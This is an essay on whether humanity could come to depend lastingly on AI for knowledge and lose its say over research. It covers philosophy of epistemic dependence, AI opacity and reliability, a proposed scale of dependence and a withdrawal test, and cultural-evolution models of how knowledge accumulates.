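# Long-run human dependence on AI for knowledge

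## The question and the argument behind it

Long-run human dependence on AI for knowledge is a possible future in which AI systems are so far ahead of people in research that humanity cannot manage without them, or has no say in what they discover. AI systems learn mostly from what people have written, and some now add results of their own. Whether this could lead to a dependence that people cannot undo is a question for philosophy and economics as much as for computer science.

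There are two pictures of how people might use AI for knowledge in the future. In one, AI is an instrument of human inquiry. A biologist who wants to know how a virus enters a cell has an AI system search the literature, propose a mechanism and plan the experiments. Even if the system did most of the work, the inquiry is hers, because at the end she can explain the mechanism to a colleague, defend it against a sceptic and try it on the next virus.

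In the other picture, people receive results that they didn't produce and can't follow. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that returns a correct answer to any question, such as a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. It doesn't explain why the answer is correct, and people may be unable to work that out. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, think that AI could go from a tool in human-led inquiry to an independent participant if people keep delegating and the systems become competent enough. In the most extreme case they describe, people depend completely on AI agents as the experts in fields that have become largely incomprehensible to humans.

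The question became pressing in October 2026, when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, much faster than mathematicians could process them (Hadari and Koberda, *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, 2026). In November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) certified a computer-checked proof of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Mathematicians had grounds to accept the proof before they could explain why it worked.

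### Basic terms

Human knowledge accumulates as each generation inherits a stock of it, adds to it and passes it on, until the stock exceeds what any one person could discover alone. An engineer designing a bridge does not first have to discover calculus or invent steel. The frontier of a field is the most advanced part of its knowledge, from which new research starts. Newcomers have to reach the frontier before they can extend it, and most need years of study to get there.

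AI systems acquire much of this stock through text. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a text that people wrote, and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Marchal and colleagues explain that this process stores a vast amount of information about the world in the parameters.

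Developers then add reinforcement learning. The system tries a problem many times, a scorer marks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of steps that scored well more likely next time. Nobody needs to know a successful solution beforehand, so this training can in principle take a system past its human sources. The scorer must be able to tell good attempts from bad ones. An ordinary program can do this for chess or a mathematical proof. Where no such program exists, according to Marchal and colleagues, developers have started to use a second model that marks answers against written criteria.

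For proofs, the scorer can be a formal verifier, a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language, such as Lean, follows from the rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person would write the numbers as 2m and 2n and add them to get 2(m + n). In Lean, the proof also needs an exact definition of "even" and a rule or earlier theorem to justify each rearrangement. A small section of code, called the kernel in the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, checks the chain for gaps. It checks proofs of ten lines and ten million lines in the same way. It cannot check whether the formal statement captures the question the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to compare the two.

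A proof can pass this check without anyone understanding why the theorem holds. Most of the debate is about this gap between knowledge and understanding. People can gain knowledge through testimony, when a reliable source tells them that something is so. Understanding means grasping why it is so, and people show it by explaining the idea, challenging it and applying it to new problems.

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified findings from understood findings. A verified finding is a result that someone has checked by accepted methods and found correct, whether or not anyone can explain why it holds. An understood finding is a verified finding that members of the human research community can explain, defend and contest. Medicine has long used findings that are only verified. In one of their examples, doctors prescribe lithium without a complete account of how it works. No single person has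 to hold all the understanding of a finding. Many specialists can share it, as long as together they can check and contest the claim and train successors to do the same.

Human direction is a separate matter. It means that accountable people decide which questions are important and what the findings mean for human ends. Heidari and Mohseni argue that the institutions and communities affected by research should set its goals and priorities, while researchers should judge hypotheses, methods and interpretations. Someone can direct research without carrying out any of it, as the head of a funding agency does.

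### The argument in five premises

The argument for expecting a bad outcome runs as follows.

1. AI systems inherit the human stock of knowledge and can extend it.
2. They will extend it faster than people do, partly because they will improve themselves.
3. People will not be able to absorb what the systems produce.
4. People will lose the ability to do the research themselves.
5. The choice of what to investigate will pass out of human hands.

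The conclusion is that humanity will develop a lasting dependence on AI, lose its influence over what is discovered, or both. Different authors defend different parts of the argument. Heidari and Mohseni, for example, accept something close to the first two premises. They assume for the sake of argument that AI does the central work of science better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort. Their worries concern the other three premises.

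Almost everyone accepts that AI systems inherit human knowledge. The dispute over premise 1 is about whether they can add to it. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) points out that even systems able to plan and carry out long tasks rely on knowledge and methods that human experts first developed, and concludes that generating, interpreting and validating knowledge remain human activities. If that is right, only people can add to the knowledge AI uses, and the argument fails at premise 1. But the conclusion does not follow from AI's reliance on earlier human work, because human researchers also rely on earlier work and still add to it.

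Premise 2 is a claim about rates. AI could outpace people without improving itself if companies ran enough copies of a competent system. That advantage would be large but bounded. Under recursive self-improvement, AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems, which would then do that research better. This loop could make the advantage grow, at least until some other input, such as computing power or laboratory time, ran short.

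The third premise has a mild reading and a severe one, which need different evidence. On the mild reading, people's understanding grows more slowly than the body of verified findings, leaving a backlog. Suppose a field has 100 verified findings, of which people understand 90, and a generation later it has 1,000, of which they understand 300. People then understand more than three times as many findings as before, but the share they understand has fallen from 90 to 30 per cent. More researchers, better teaching or a slower release of results could shrink such a backlog. The premise also depends on what "absorb" includes. Hadari and Koberda distinguish understanding a result from what they call making sense, which is fitting whole bodies of results into the wider landscape of a field and revising that landscape to accommodate them. They think making sense can be even slower, so people might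 follow each new proof and still fall behind in understanding how the proofs fit together.

The severe reading is that human understanding has a ceiling. Hadari and Koberda consider a world in which the frontier of mathematics lies permanently beyond human mathematicians, even with AI assistance, and perhaps beyond what any human could comprehend even if a superintelligent system explained it. Teaching would not help in that world. They offer this as an extreme hypothetical, not a prediction, and the five-premise argument does not strictly need it, since a backlog that never stops growing would be enough.

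Premise 4 concerns skills rather than the findings covered by premise 3. A community that could not follow the latest AI results might still be able to do the older kind of research. If someone then switched off the AI systems, its members would return to the last results they understood and continue from there, more slowly. They could not do this if they had also lost the skills. The proposed cause of that loss is a break in training. Each generation of researchers learns by doing the simpler parts of the work under supervision, and Hadari and Koberda note that AI can perform the tasks through which earlier generations became experts.

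The fifth premise can come true without the third or the fourth. A funding agency whose staff understand their field might let an AI system rank the proposals, find the rankings good, and after some years stop reading the proposals. In an intermediate case, a few companies supply the AI systems that science depends on. Heidari and Mohseni observe that the companies' design choices will then make some questions easier to pursue than others. People are still choosing, though they may not answer to anyone outside the company. This already weakens human direction by the definition above.

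People depend on a body of results they cannot follow or reproduce only if they also rely on it for something they are unwilling or unable to give up, such as medicines or the power grid. The argument usually leaves this condition unstated. A thousand unreadable theorems that nobody used, for example, would not create dependence. Heidari and Mohseni suggest judging how far a field depends on AI partly by the size of the gap between what it has verified and what it understands. This measure should be used with caution, because how much the gap matters depends on which findings fall into it, not only on how many. They accordingly want explanation to begin with findings whose failure would do serious harm or on which many others rest.

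### Two outcomes that can come apart

Epistemic dependence means relying on another person or system for a belief whose grounds one cannot check oneself. It is ordinary, because nobody has time to master every subject, a point Marchal and colleagues take from the philosopher John Hardwig. Lasting dependence is a much narrower term for dependence on AI that people could not end within about a generation even if they wanted to. The time limit excludes reliance that would merely be expensive or unpleasant to give up. A generation is roughly the time needed to train new researchers, and some of their teachers, more or less from scratch.

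Loss of influence means that people no longer decide what gets investigated or what the findings are for. The two outcomes are distinct, although they often appear together in discussions of AI and each could make the other more likely.

In the oracle case, people depend on AI long-term without losing influence. They choose every question and decide what to do with every answer, and a parliament could vote on the list of questions. But nobody can explain why the vaccine works or could carry on if the oracle disappeared.

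A society could lose influence over research without depending on AI for knowledge. Hadari and Koberda argue that societies should keep up skilled communities of human mathematicians even if those communities no longer produce anything at the frontier. To extend their hypothetical, a society might do this well, with mathematicians who teach, argue and prove theorems, and engineers who use only mathematics that those people understand. Meanwhile, AI systems could work far ahead on problems of their own choosing and publish results that no human institution asked for. The society would lose nothing it relies on if the systems stopped, but it would have no say in the direction of frontier research.

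The same authors use the term "epistemic self-governance" to help distinguish the two. It means people's ability to govern their own dependencies: to choose their questions, the standards by which they judge claims and the way they interpret what they know. The authors distinguish this from epistemic independence, which they consider incoherent because everyone relies on other people, texts and instruments. A society can therefore be deeply dependent and still govern itself, though a dependence it could never leave would severely test its ability to do so.

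### Neighbouring questions

Misinformation is a separate problem, because the five-premise argument would still hold if AI systems never made a mistake. Greater accuracy might even strengthen it, since people have less reason to keep checking a source that is always right. Errors do matter indirectly, because a community that has lost its understanding would struggle to notice them.

One person's overreliance on a chatbot is different from a community's long-run dependence on AI for knowledge. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduces the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that a user feels they have an answer without having judged it. This can happen to a student whose textbook explains the subject well. In that case, the community still has the understanding the student lacks and can teach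 it to them.

The reverse can happen too. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines when it is rational to follow an AI system, particularly one more accurate than human experts. Even if everyone always made that decision correctly, with doctors following the more accurate diagnosis and chemists the better synthesis, both professions could end up with nobody able to do the work unaided. Even sound advice to individual users therefore does not answer the question about humanity as a whole.

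The most closely related concern is the loss of political or economic power. Marchal and colleagues describe people relying more and more on AI agents to process information, and borrow the phrase "gradual disempowerment" from a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues. A society that cannot follow its own science will probably find it harder to govern itself. But either problem could occur without the other. Citizens could keep their votes, property and courts while none of them understood the research behind their medicines, and a few firms or officials could take power from everyone else even if human scientists understood every result and could reproduce it.

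## When relying on others for knowledge becomes a problem

Most people take medicines without knowing the research behind them. If this is reasonable, relying on an AI system for the same research may be too, and the dependence described in the five-premise argument might be no worse than the dependence people already live with. This depends on what makes ordinary reliance reasonable and whether AI has the same features.

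### Why it can be rational to take an expert's word

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, notes that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to collect it for all of them. He then describes a person A, who has researched a claim and has evidence for it, and a person B, who has not but has good reasons to believe that A has. Hardwig argues that B therefore has good reasons to believe the claim.

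Suppose A, a cancer researcher, tells B that laetrile, a supposed remedy, doesn't cure cancer. B has checked A's credentials, so B has evidence that A knows the subject, but this adds nothing to the case against laetrile. B can pass the claim on to a friend, who can pass it on again, but someone at the start of the chain must have evidence that laetrile doesn't work.

B can be in a much weaker position than this. Hardwig allows that B may lack the talent to do the research, may be unable to judge A's evidence, and may not even understand it. He is in this position himself with relativity physics, since he can't read the books that support it and, after his struggle with first-year calculus, suspects he never could. He still thinks B's belief is rational. People in a complex culture collectively know far more that is relevant to a belief than any one of them can learn. If beliefs like B's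 were irrational, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, which seems absurd.

Hardwig argues that B could study a few subjects and think for himself about them, but if he tried this for every subject he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Asking other experts about A is sensible, though it only makes the chain of trust longer. B can also raise objections, but only someone with A's training can tell whether they are any good.

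The main reason a lay person can rationally refuse to defer to an expert is suspicion that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to lay people than to the expert's peers, who can test the arguments directly and will discover the dishonesty. Lay people therefore rely on other experts to expose the dishonest ones. They would lose that protection in a field where no human could test the arguments.

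Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, after roughly as much work on the equipment. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many contributors to such a paper would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result called for it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

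Hardwig gives two possible answers to the question of who knows the result, and leaves the reader to choose between them. Perhaps a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or fully understanding it. Or perhaps the community knows it and no individual does, which preserves the old idea that a knower must have evidence and understanding. Either way, people did each part of the work, and a sceptic could in principle ask them about it.

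### Science beyond human abilities

*Extending Ourselves* (Humphreys, 2004) compares computational methods with scientific instruments. A telescope extends what people can observe, and a simulation extends the mathematics they can apply to the world. Humphreys argues that, as a result, human abilities are no longer the final standard of what is correct in science.

Humphreys distinguished two ways in which a process can be opaque to someone, as described in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023). In the ordinary case, the person doesn't know everything relevant about the process but could learn it. A process is essentially opaque if the person could never know everything relevant about it because of their nature. By 2009, Humphreys thought that the computations in some scientific simulations were already too fast and complex for any person or group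 to follow.

Koskinen argues that large neural networks break the chain of trust that Hardwig and his successors describe. On their view, trust differs from mere reliance because a colleague can betray you, which an object such as a rope cannot do. A biologist who uses a microscope she doesn't understand is really trusting the people who designed it and do understand it. But even the developers of a large neural network cannot fully explain how it reaches its results, so nobody can answer for it as the designers can for the microscope.

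Opacity alone does not set AI apart, however. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense. Nobody can watch a physicist's brain arrive at a conclusion. Koskinen accepts that researchers don't fully see into their own thinking either, and that scientists document their work partly so that others can check it. So people don't need to follow the process that produced a result if they can follow the reasons offered for it. For example, a neural network might produce a one-page proof that any mathematics student can follow, even if nobody understands the network itself.

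### Whether reliability is enough

Cases are harder when the system gives an answer without reasons, or with reasons that nobody can follow. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues that even these raise no new problem. His example is AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. He argues that scientists don't have to trust AlphaFold2 itself, but they do need compelling empirical evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand, and they need to be able to trust the researchers who tested it. Those researchers don't need to understand how the system works inside.

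Hardwig's chain ends with someone who has evidence for the claim itself, whereas the testers have evidence about AlphaFold2's record, and for many proteins nobody has any other evidence about the shape. Ortmann's position therefore works only if a good record can stand in for direct evidence. Durán, a philosopher of computing, argues that it can. On his general theory, an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and the signs of reliability include formal methods, performance measures and expert judgement. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) makes a similar concession by counting AlphaFold's predictions as scientific knowledge and giving up the claim that scientific knowledge can never be strongly opaque.

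AlphaFold2's track record covers only proteins whose shapes researchers have also determined in the laboratory. Relying on it for any other protein means assuming that it does as well there, which is reasonable when the new proteins resemble the old ones. Koskinen describes a case where a similar assumption failed. Researchers designed a small, colourful patch that anyone could print, and programs for recognising objects in photographs classified almost any scene containing it as a toaster, for reasons that aren't entirely clear. Ortmann can reply that he only asks for reliability in a given context, but then people need to know where that context ends, which can be hard to find out with an opaque system.

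Heidari and Mohseni answer Ortmann differently, arguing that when people depend on a human expert, someone in the community still understands the result and can be questioned, contradicted and held responsible. When they depend on an AI result that no human understands, the community has no such person. Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they think science also aims at understanding, and much of their disagreement with Ortmann is about what science is for. Their argument doesn't show that relying on AlphaFold2 is irrational, and Ortmann's doesn't show that a community loses nothing by relying on it.

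An obvious objection is that the community that understands need not be human, since people can question AI systems too and may get better answers than from a busy professor. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a society can explain and contest claims about its world only if people in that society have the understanding to do so. They also argue that today's AI systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members, although people can hold the developers to account. They accept that future systems might become accountable in these ways, so their point about sanctions depends on present arrangements. Their point that people themselves must have the understanding would still apply, but it will mostly persuade readers who already think that people ought to govern their own affairs.

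### The oracle

Heidari and Mohseni's oracle, which is always right and never explains its answers, is a good test of both positions. In the thought experiment its accuracy is given, but in practice people would have to test it. They could put a new vaccine through a clinical trial, image a protein in a laboratory, or run a proof through a checking program. If honest researchers did this often enough, the oracle would meet Ortmann's conditions for these kinds of questions. Heidari and Mohseni agree that people should use its answers, but they object that nobody could explain the vaccine, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared. Ortmann's conditions don't address this objection, because people can't tell from the oracle's record what they could do without it.

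Suppose people ask whether a newly designed microbe will still be harmless after 200 years in the wild. No trial can settle this in time to be useful. A thousand correct answers about vaccines are some reason to believe the oracle, but they are far from compelling evidence about microbes over two centuries. Heidari and Mohseni similarly argue that an AI's accuracy so far doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate in new domains or that it pursues human ends. They want a check that doesn't rely entirely on the systems being checked. Ortmann's conditions also fail on questions like this, so both sides should see a problem. How serious it is in practice depends on how many such answers people come to act on.

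### Whether science has always lost understanding

Heidari and Mohseni also consider the objection that losing understanding is nothing new in science. Most physicists use instruments built on results they could not derive themselves, and researchers use software for statistical calculations they no longer do by hand. On this view, there is no reason to worry about AI, because science has survived these earlier losses.

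Some argue that AI differs from earlier tools in two ways. First, when people stopped doing a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers or teachers. Most users of statistical software may have forgotten the formulas, but some statisticians know them. With AI, the understanding may not pass to anyone. Second, earlier tools took over single steps and left people to judge the results. Even the computer proof of the four-colour theorem followed a strategy that humans had designed. AI can perform the whole cycle of research, including the checking that would otherwise expose its errors.

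The reply is convincing about statistics, but "usually" allows for exceptions. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and no specialist elsewhere had one either. They were not helpless, because they could still test the drugs, make them and adjust the doses.

AI may be able to carry out the whole research cycle, but people can decide how much of it to hand over. A laboratory that lets an AI system design and run its experiments, but has its own staff judge the results, is still using AI much as earlier scientists used their tools. That would change if the staff were no longer able to judge the results, or no longer had the authority to.

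### Governing a dependence

That kind of control is part of epistemic self-governance. Hadari and Koberda distinguish this from complete independence, which nobody has. A town that buys its weather forecasts depends on the forecasters, but it governs that dependence if it can compare the forecasts with the weather, demand an explanation after a week of bad forecasts, and change supplier.

Hadari and Koberda describe the loss of this control by adapting an idea from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if that power is never used, as with the slave of a kind master. Similarly, Hadari and Koberda propose that a community suffers epistemic domination if it depends entirely on systems that it cannot question, scrutinise, replace or govern. They argue that such a community has lost a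 form of intellectual autonomy, even if the systems are extremely reliable.

If this is right, Ortmann's conditions cannot rule out domination, just as a master's kindness does not make a slave free. But it is not obvious who the master would be when people depend on AI. In Pettit's account, a master is someone with a will of their own. If an AI system has no aims, the better candidate is the company that runs it and can change it, withdraw it or raise its price.

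People can also become freer from domination without understanding more. Suppose five rival companies each ran an oracle, and anyone could switch between them. People would be much harder to dominate, because no supplier could dictate terms, but they would understand vaccines no better. Hadari and Koberda admit that appealing to self-governance doesn't settle why people should want to govern themselves, and they offer further arguments for why they should.

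### A scale of dependence

These arguments depend on how much people can still do for themselves. The following scale and the withdrawal test after it are original to this report.

1. People could do the work themselves, but they delegate it.
2. People could not produce the results, but they can check each one and follow the reasons for it.
3. People cannot follow the reasons, but they can confirm that the results are reliable. They might use trials, a track record or a checking program that they understand.
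4. People cannot confirm that the results are reliable without using another AI system.

A shopkeeper who adds up the day's takings on a calculator is at level 1. A large school that uses a program to write its timetable is at level 2 if nobody on the staff could produce one as good. The staff can still check that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once, and they can see why chemistry had to move to Tuesday. Lithium treatment is at level 3, because trials show that it works but nobody fully understands how. Moving from level 2 to level 3 roughly means going from findings that people understand to findings that they have only verified.

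The scale is meant for communities. Hardwig's lay person is at level 3 or below for most of what they believe, and often has to ask one expert about another. This does little harm as long as the specialists are at level 1 or 2. The worry about AI is that specialists might move down the scale too.

None of the three everyday cases is at level 4. A community would reach it if, for example, AI systems wrote software too long for anyone to read, and other AI systems designed and ran all the tests. Using a second AI system as a checker makes the chain longer, just as asking another expert about A does. The checker helps if people have tried it on cases they can judge for themselves, but it helps much less if both systems learned from the same material and make the same mistakes. At this level people would lack the independent evidence that Ortmann asks for.

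### The withdrawal test

The scale describes what people can do while the systems are running. The withdrawal test is whether people could still explain, repair and extend what they rely on if the systems were removed or distrusted. It develops Heidari and Mohseni's worry about losing the oracle. For them, understanding also includes keeping the skills of research, so that a community is never wholly dependent on one AI system.

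A community could cope with losing an AI system and still fail badly if it learned that the system had been unreliable. If a company shut down its system, the results people already had would be as good as before, but they would struggle to get new ones. If people discovered that the system had been giving subtly wrong answers for ten years, they would also have to work out which of the old results to keep.

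The shopkeeper passes easily, since the work can be done by hand, though more slowly. The school would have a worse timetable next year, but its staff could explain the current one and fix a clash by hand. For lithium, imagine that an AI system had discovered the treatment and then vanished. Doctors could still prescribe it, adjust the dose, and run new trials if they doubted the original evidence. They would struggle to explain how it works, or to use an explanation to design a better drug. So a treatment can be fairly far down the scale and still do reasonably well on the test if people can make it and run trials of it themselves.

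The test also needs a time limit. A community that would fail it tomorrow but could train enough people to pass within about a generation depends on AI now, but not in the long run.

The amount of knowledge people rely on others for also matters. If AlphaFold2 disappeared, biologists could go back to determining protein structures in the laboratory, one at a time. The more predictions they had been using, the longer it would take to replace them. Whether biologists would pass the test depends on how many of those predictions medicine had come to need.

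## How knowledge accumulates and what AI systems inherit

AlphaFold2 learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out, and predicted structures that nobody had determined. Premise 1 of the argument is that AI systems can do this for human knowledge in general, inheriting what people know and adding to it. People have done the same for many thousands of years, and researchers who study cultural evolution have tried to explain how. Their explanation can help us judge what AI systems can and can't inherit.

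### The ratchet

In the 1990s, the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a device that lets a cog turn in only one direction. Somebody invents a crude tool and others copy it, perhaps for many generations without change. Then somebody improves it, others copy the improvement, and the process repeats. Like the ratchet's teeth, copying keeps the tool from slipping back to the crude version.

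Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the field, stressed that the result is behaviour no individual could have invented alone. To live in the Kalahari desert, the !Kung San need to know which plants are edible, where to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit have the same kind of brain but need different skills to live in the Arctic. Both groups learn most of what they need from other people.

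Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, give four conditions for cumulative cultural evolution: somebody does something new, others learn it from them, it works better than the old behavior, and this happens repeatedly, so that improvements build on each other. Meerkat pups can learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but no meerkat improves on the practice, so nothing accumulates. In an experiment with homing pigeons, by contrast, researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird of a pair with a novice, and the pairs found shorter routes home over five such "generations".

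People lose accumulated knowledge when they fail to copy it accurately. An apprentice who watches a net-maker will miss some details and misremember others, and the apprentice's own pupils will start from that poorer version. If nobody makes up the loss, the skill gets worse with each generation.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) turned this into a mathematical model. The model is about a skill such as making nets or arrows, though he later explained that by "skill" he also meant knowledge (Henrich, 2006).

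Imagine N people, each with a certain level of skill. Everyone in the next generation tries to copy the most skilled of them. Most of these attempts fall short, and the most common result is α points below the person copied. The attempts also vary, by an amount that depends on β, and a few learners end up better than the person they copied through luck or experiment. From one generation to the next, average skill then changes by

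−α + β(ε + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N and ε is a constant, about 0.577.

The formula combines a gain and a loss. Learners gain by copying the best person, who is on average β × ln N points above the rest of the group. This lead grows with group size, for the same reason that the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Learners lose because their copies are imperfect, on average α − εβ points worse than the original. (The loss is slightly less than α because Henrich uses a lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution, in which the luckiest attempts land further from the typical result than the unluckiest ones.) Average skill rises if the gain is bigger than the loss.

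Suppose α is 8 and β is 1. The average copy is then 7.42 points worse than the original. Among 4,000 people, the best copy is about 8.29 points above the average copy, so skill rises by about 0.87 points per generation. Among 1,000 people, the best copy is only 6.91 points above the average, and skill falls by about 0.52 points per generation. The two effects cancel at a population N of about 1,670, where ln N is 7.42. In general, the threshold population is e^(α/β − ε).

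For an easier skill, with α at 5 and β still at 1, the threshold is only about 83 people. A group that shrank from 4,000 to 1,000 would therefore keep improving its easy skills while losing the hard ones. Henrich's examples of hard skills include making bone-tipped arrows in Tierra del Fuego, which took 14 steps and seven tools. Small mistakes could ruin the arrow.

### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, some 4,000 people lived there, and Henrich estimates that about 800 to 1,000 of them would have been learning any particular skill. The Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and many kinds of net.

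The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians once made more bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Stone tools improved a little over the same period, as the model predicts for easier skills.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject Henrich's account in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They say that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. If they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, Henrich's model doesn't explain the loss.

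Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the best person. In small societies children seem to learn mostly from their parents, and if they learned only from their parents, population size would have no effect on the complexity of technology. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation for complex technology, such as environmental risk. Only two found that population size mattered.

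Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that people learn from their parents first and then copy anyone they see doing better. Henrich's original paper had already allowed for this. If learners copy the best person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues add that the relevant population is everyone who shares information, which may be much larger than the local group a census counts. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test because few studies measure who learns from whom.

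Other evidence is just as mixed. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced Henrich's lopsided curve with a bell curve and found that populations still lost skill when they shrank, though they had to shrink further. But Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size mattered much less under a different definition of complexity. Henrich and colleagues cite several laboratory experiments in which larger groups accumulated more skill, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) reports one with the opposite result. Participants' paper planes flew further over successive generations if each person had one predecessor to copy, but not if they had two or four, possibly because the extra examples overloaded their memory.

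Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a shrinking population causes people to lose skills. But premise 1 requires only the model's more basic idea that a skill can improve despite imperfect copying if people's attempts vary and learners favour the better ones. The premise doesn't depend on Tasmania or on population size.

### The burden of knowledge

In Henrich's model, a skill is no harder to learn after a hundred generations of improvement than at the start. Real learners have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. Mesoudi and Thornton report that some later models include this by making people learn skills in order, and that progress can slow as learning takes more effort.

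*The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by the economist Benjamin Jones, argues that newcomers can respond to a growing stock of knowledge by studying for longer or by studying a narrower subject. Those who specialise need to work with people who know the rest. As knowledge grows, inventors should therefore be older on average, more specialised and more reliant on teams.

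Jones found all three trends in American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Their chance of switching fields between patents fell by about 6 per cent per decade, and the number of inventors per patent rose by about 17 per cent per decade. At that rate, the average team would double in size in about 44 years. The paper by 99 physicists that Hardwig described is an extreme example of this trend toward larger teams.

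Each trend could have another cause. Students might stay at university longer because employers want more qualifications, and teams might grow because working with people far away has become easier. Jones's comparison between fields is harder to explain in these ways, because it found that inventors were more specialised and worked in larger teams in fields where new patents built on a larger body of earlier ones.

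If Jones is right, human knowledge becomes harder to extend as it grows, because each new researcher has to start from the beginning and learn enough to reach the frontier. When they retire or die, someone else has to repeat that learning.

### What a language model takes over

Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) extend this research to AI in *Machine Culture*, arguing that intelligent machines now take part in all three processes by which culture evolves. Machines produce new variants, such as game strategies, and pass culture on, as when a chatbot explains calculus to a student. They also affect which variants survive, since recommendation algorithms influence what people see and copy. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly describes language models as both reservoirs of cultural information and channels for it.

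*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that a machine's discovery becomes part of human culture only if people can learn it and see that it works. AI systems might also accumulate knowledge among themselves, and the models of human culture suggest they would have some advantages and face some limits in doing so.

AI systems' clearest advantage is in copying. A company can copy a trained language model by copying a file, and the new copy can do whatever the old one could. In Henrich's terms, α is zero. But β is also zero because the copies don't differ, so the formula gives no change. Perfect copying preserves a skill but doesn't improve it, so variation has to come from elsewhere. Developers can add some randomness to a model's answers, so that its copies try different approaches to the same problem, or change how they train the next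 model.

AI systems can copy each other without loss, but they copy an imperfect version of what people wrote. A model may have learned a famous theorem perfectly and a little-known one badly, because the famous one appeared in thousands of its training documents and the other in two or three.

Companies can also run many copies of a model at once. Even if each copy counted as a separate learner in Henrich's formula, the benefit would be smaller than the number of copies suggests, because the formula uses the logarithm of N, the number of learners. Going from a thousand learners to a million adds only 6.9β to the change in each generation, whereas doubling β, the variety among attempts, would double the whole positive part of the formula. Copies of one model may also resemble a single person making many attempts more than a crowd of people with different backgrounds. If they all favour the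 same approach, a million copies may find little that a thousand would miss.

Vaesen points out that the formula probably overestimates what a larger population gains, because it assumes that learners can always find the best example. This assumption was safe when Henrich was explaining a loss, since people who were worse at finding the best net-maker would have lost the skill even sooner. It isn't safe for predicting a gain, since people who can't tell which of a million AI-generated proofs are correct would get little use from them.

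A language model also avoids much of the burden of knowledge. Jones's inventors specialise because nobody has time to learn everything, but developers can train one model on text from almost every field. This matters because much invention combines existing ideas. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study which found that the share of patents combining two or more earlier patents has risen since 1870, and that these are now much more common than other patents. A model trained on both metallurgy and dentistry could help identify a connection that a metallurgist and a dentist would find only if they happened to talk. However, broad training doesn't guarantee that the model can judge which connections are worth pursuing.

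Each human researcher may need 25 years or more of education, whereas a developer trains an AI model once, over weeks or months, and every copy starts with what that model learned. The burden of knowledge remains, since a larger written record takes more computing power to learn, but developers only have to repeat the training for each new model.

### What people never wrote down

AI systems inherit much less of the knowledge that people have not put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most cyclists couldn't state the rule they follow to keep their balance, and reading the rule wouldn't teach anyone to ride.

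In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi recalled a machine for blowing light bulbs that a Hungarian factory had imported. An identical machine was working well in Germany, but the Hungarian factory went a whole year without producing a flawless bulb because its workers lacked the knack of running the machine.

Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, which other researchers had already described in print. He found no laboratory that had built a working laser from the written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

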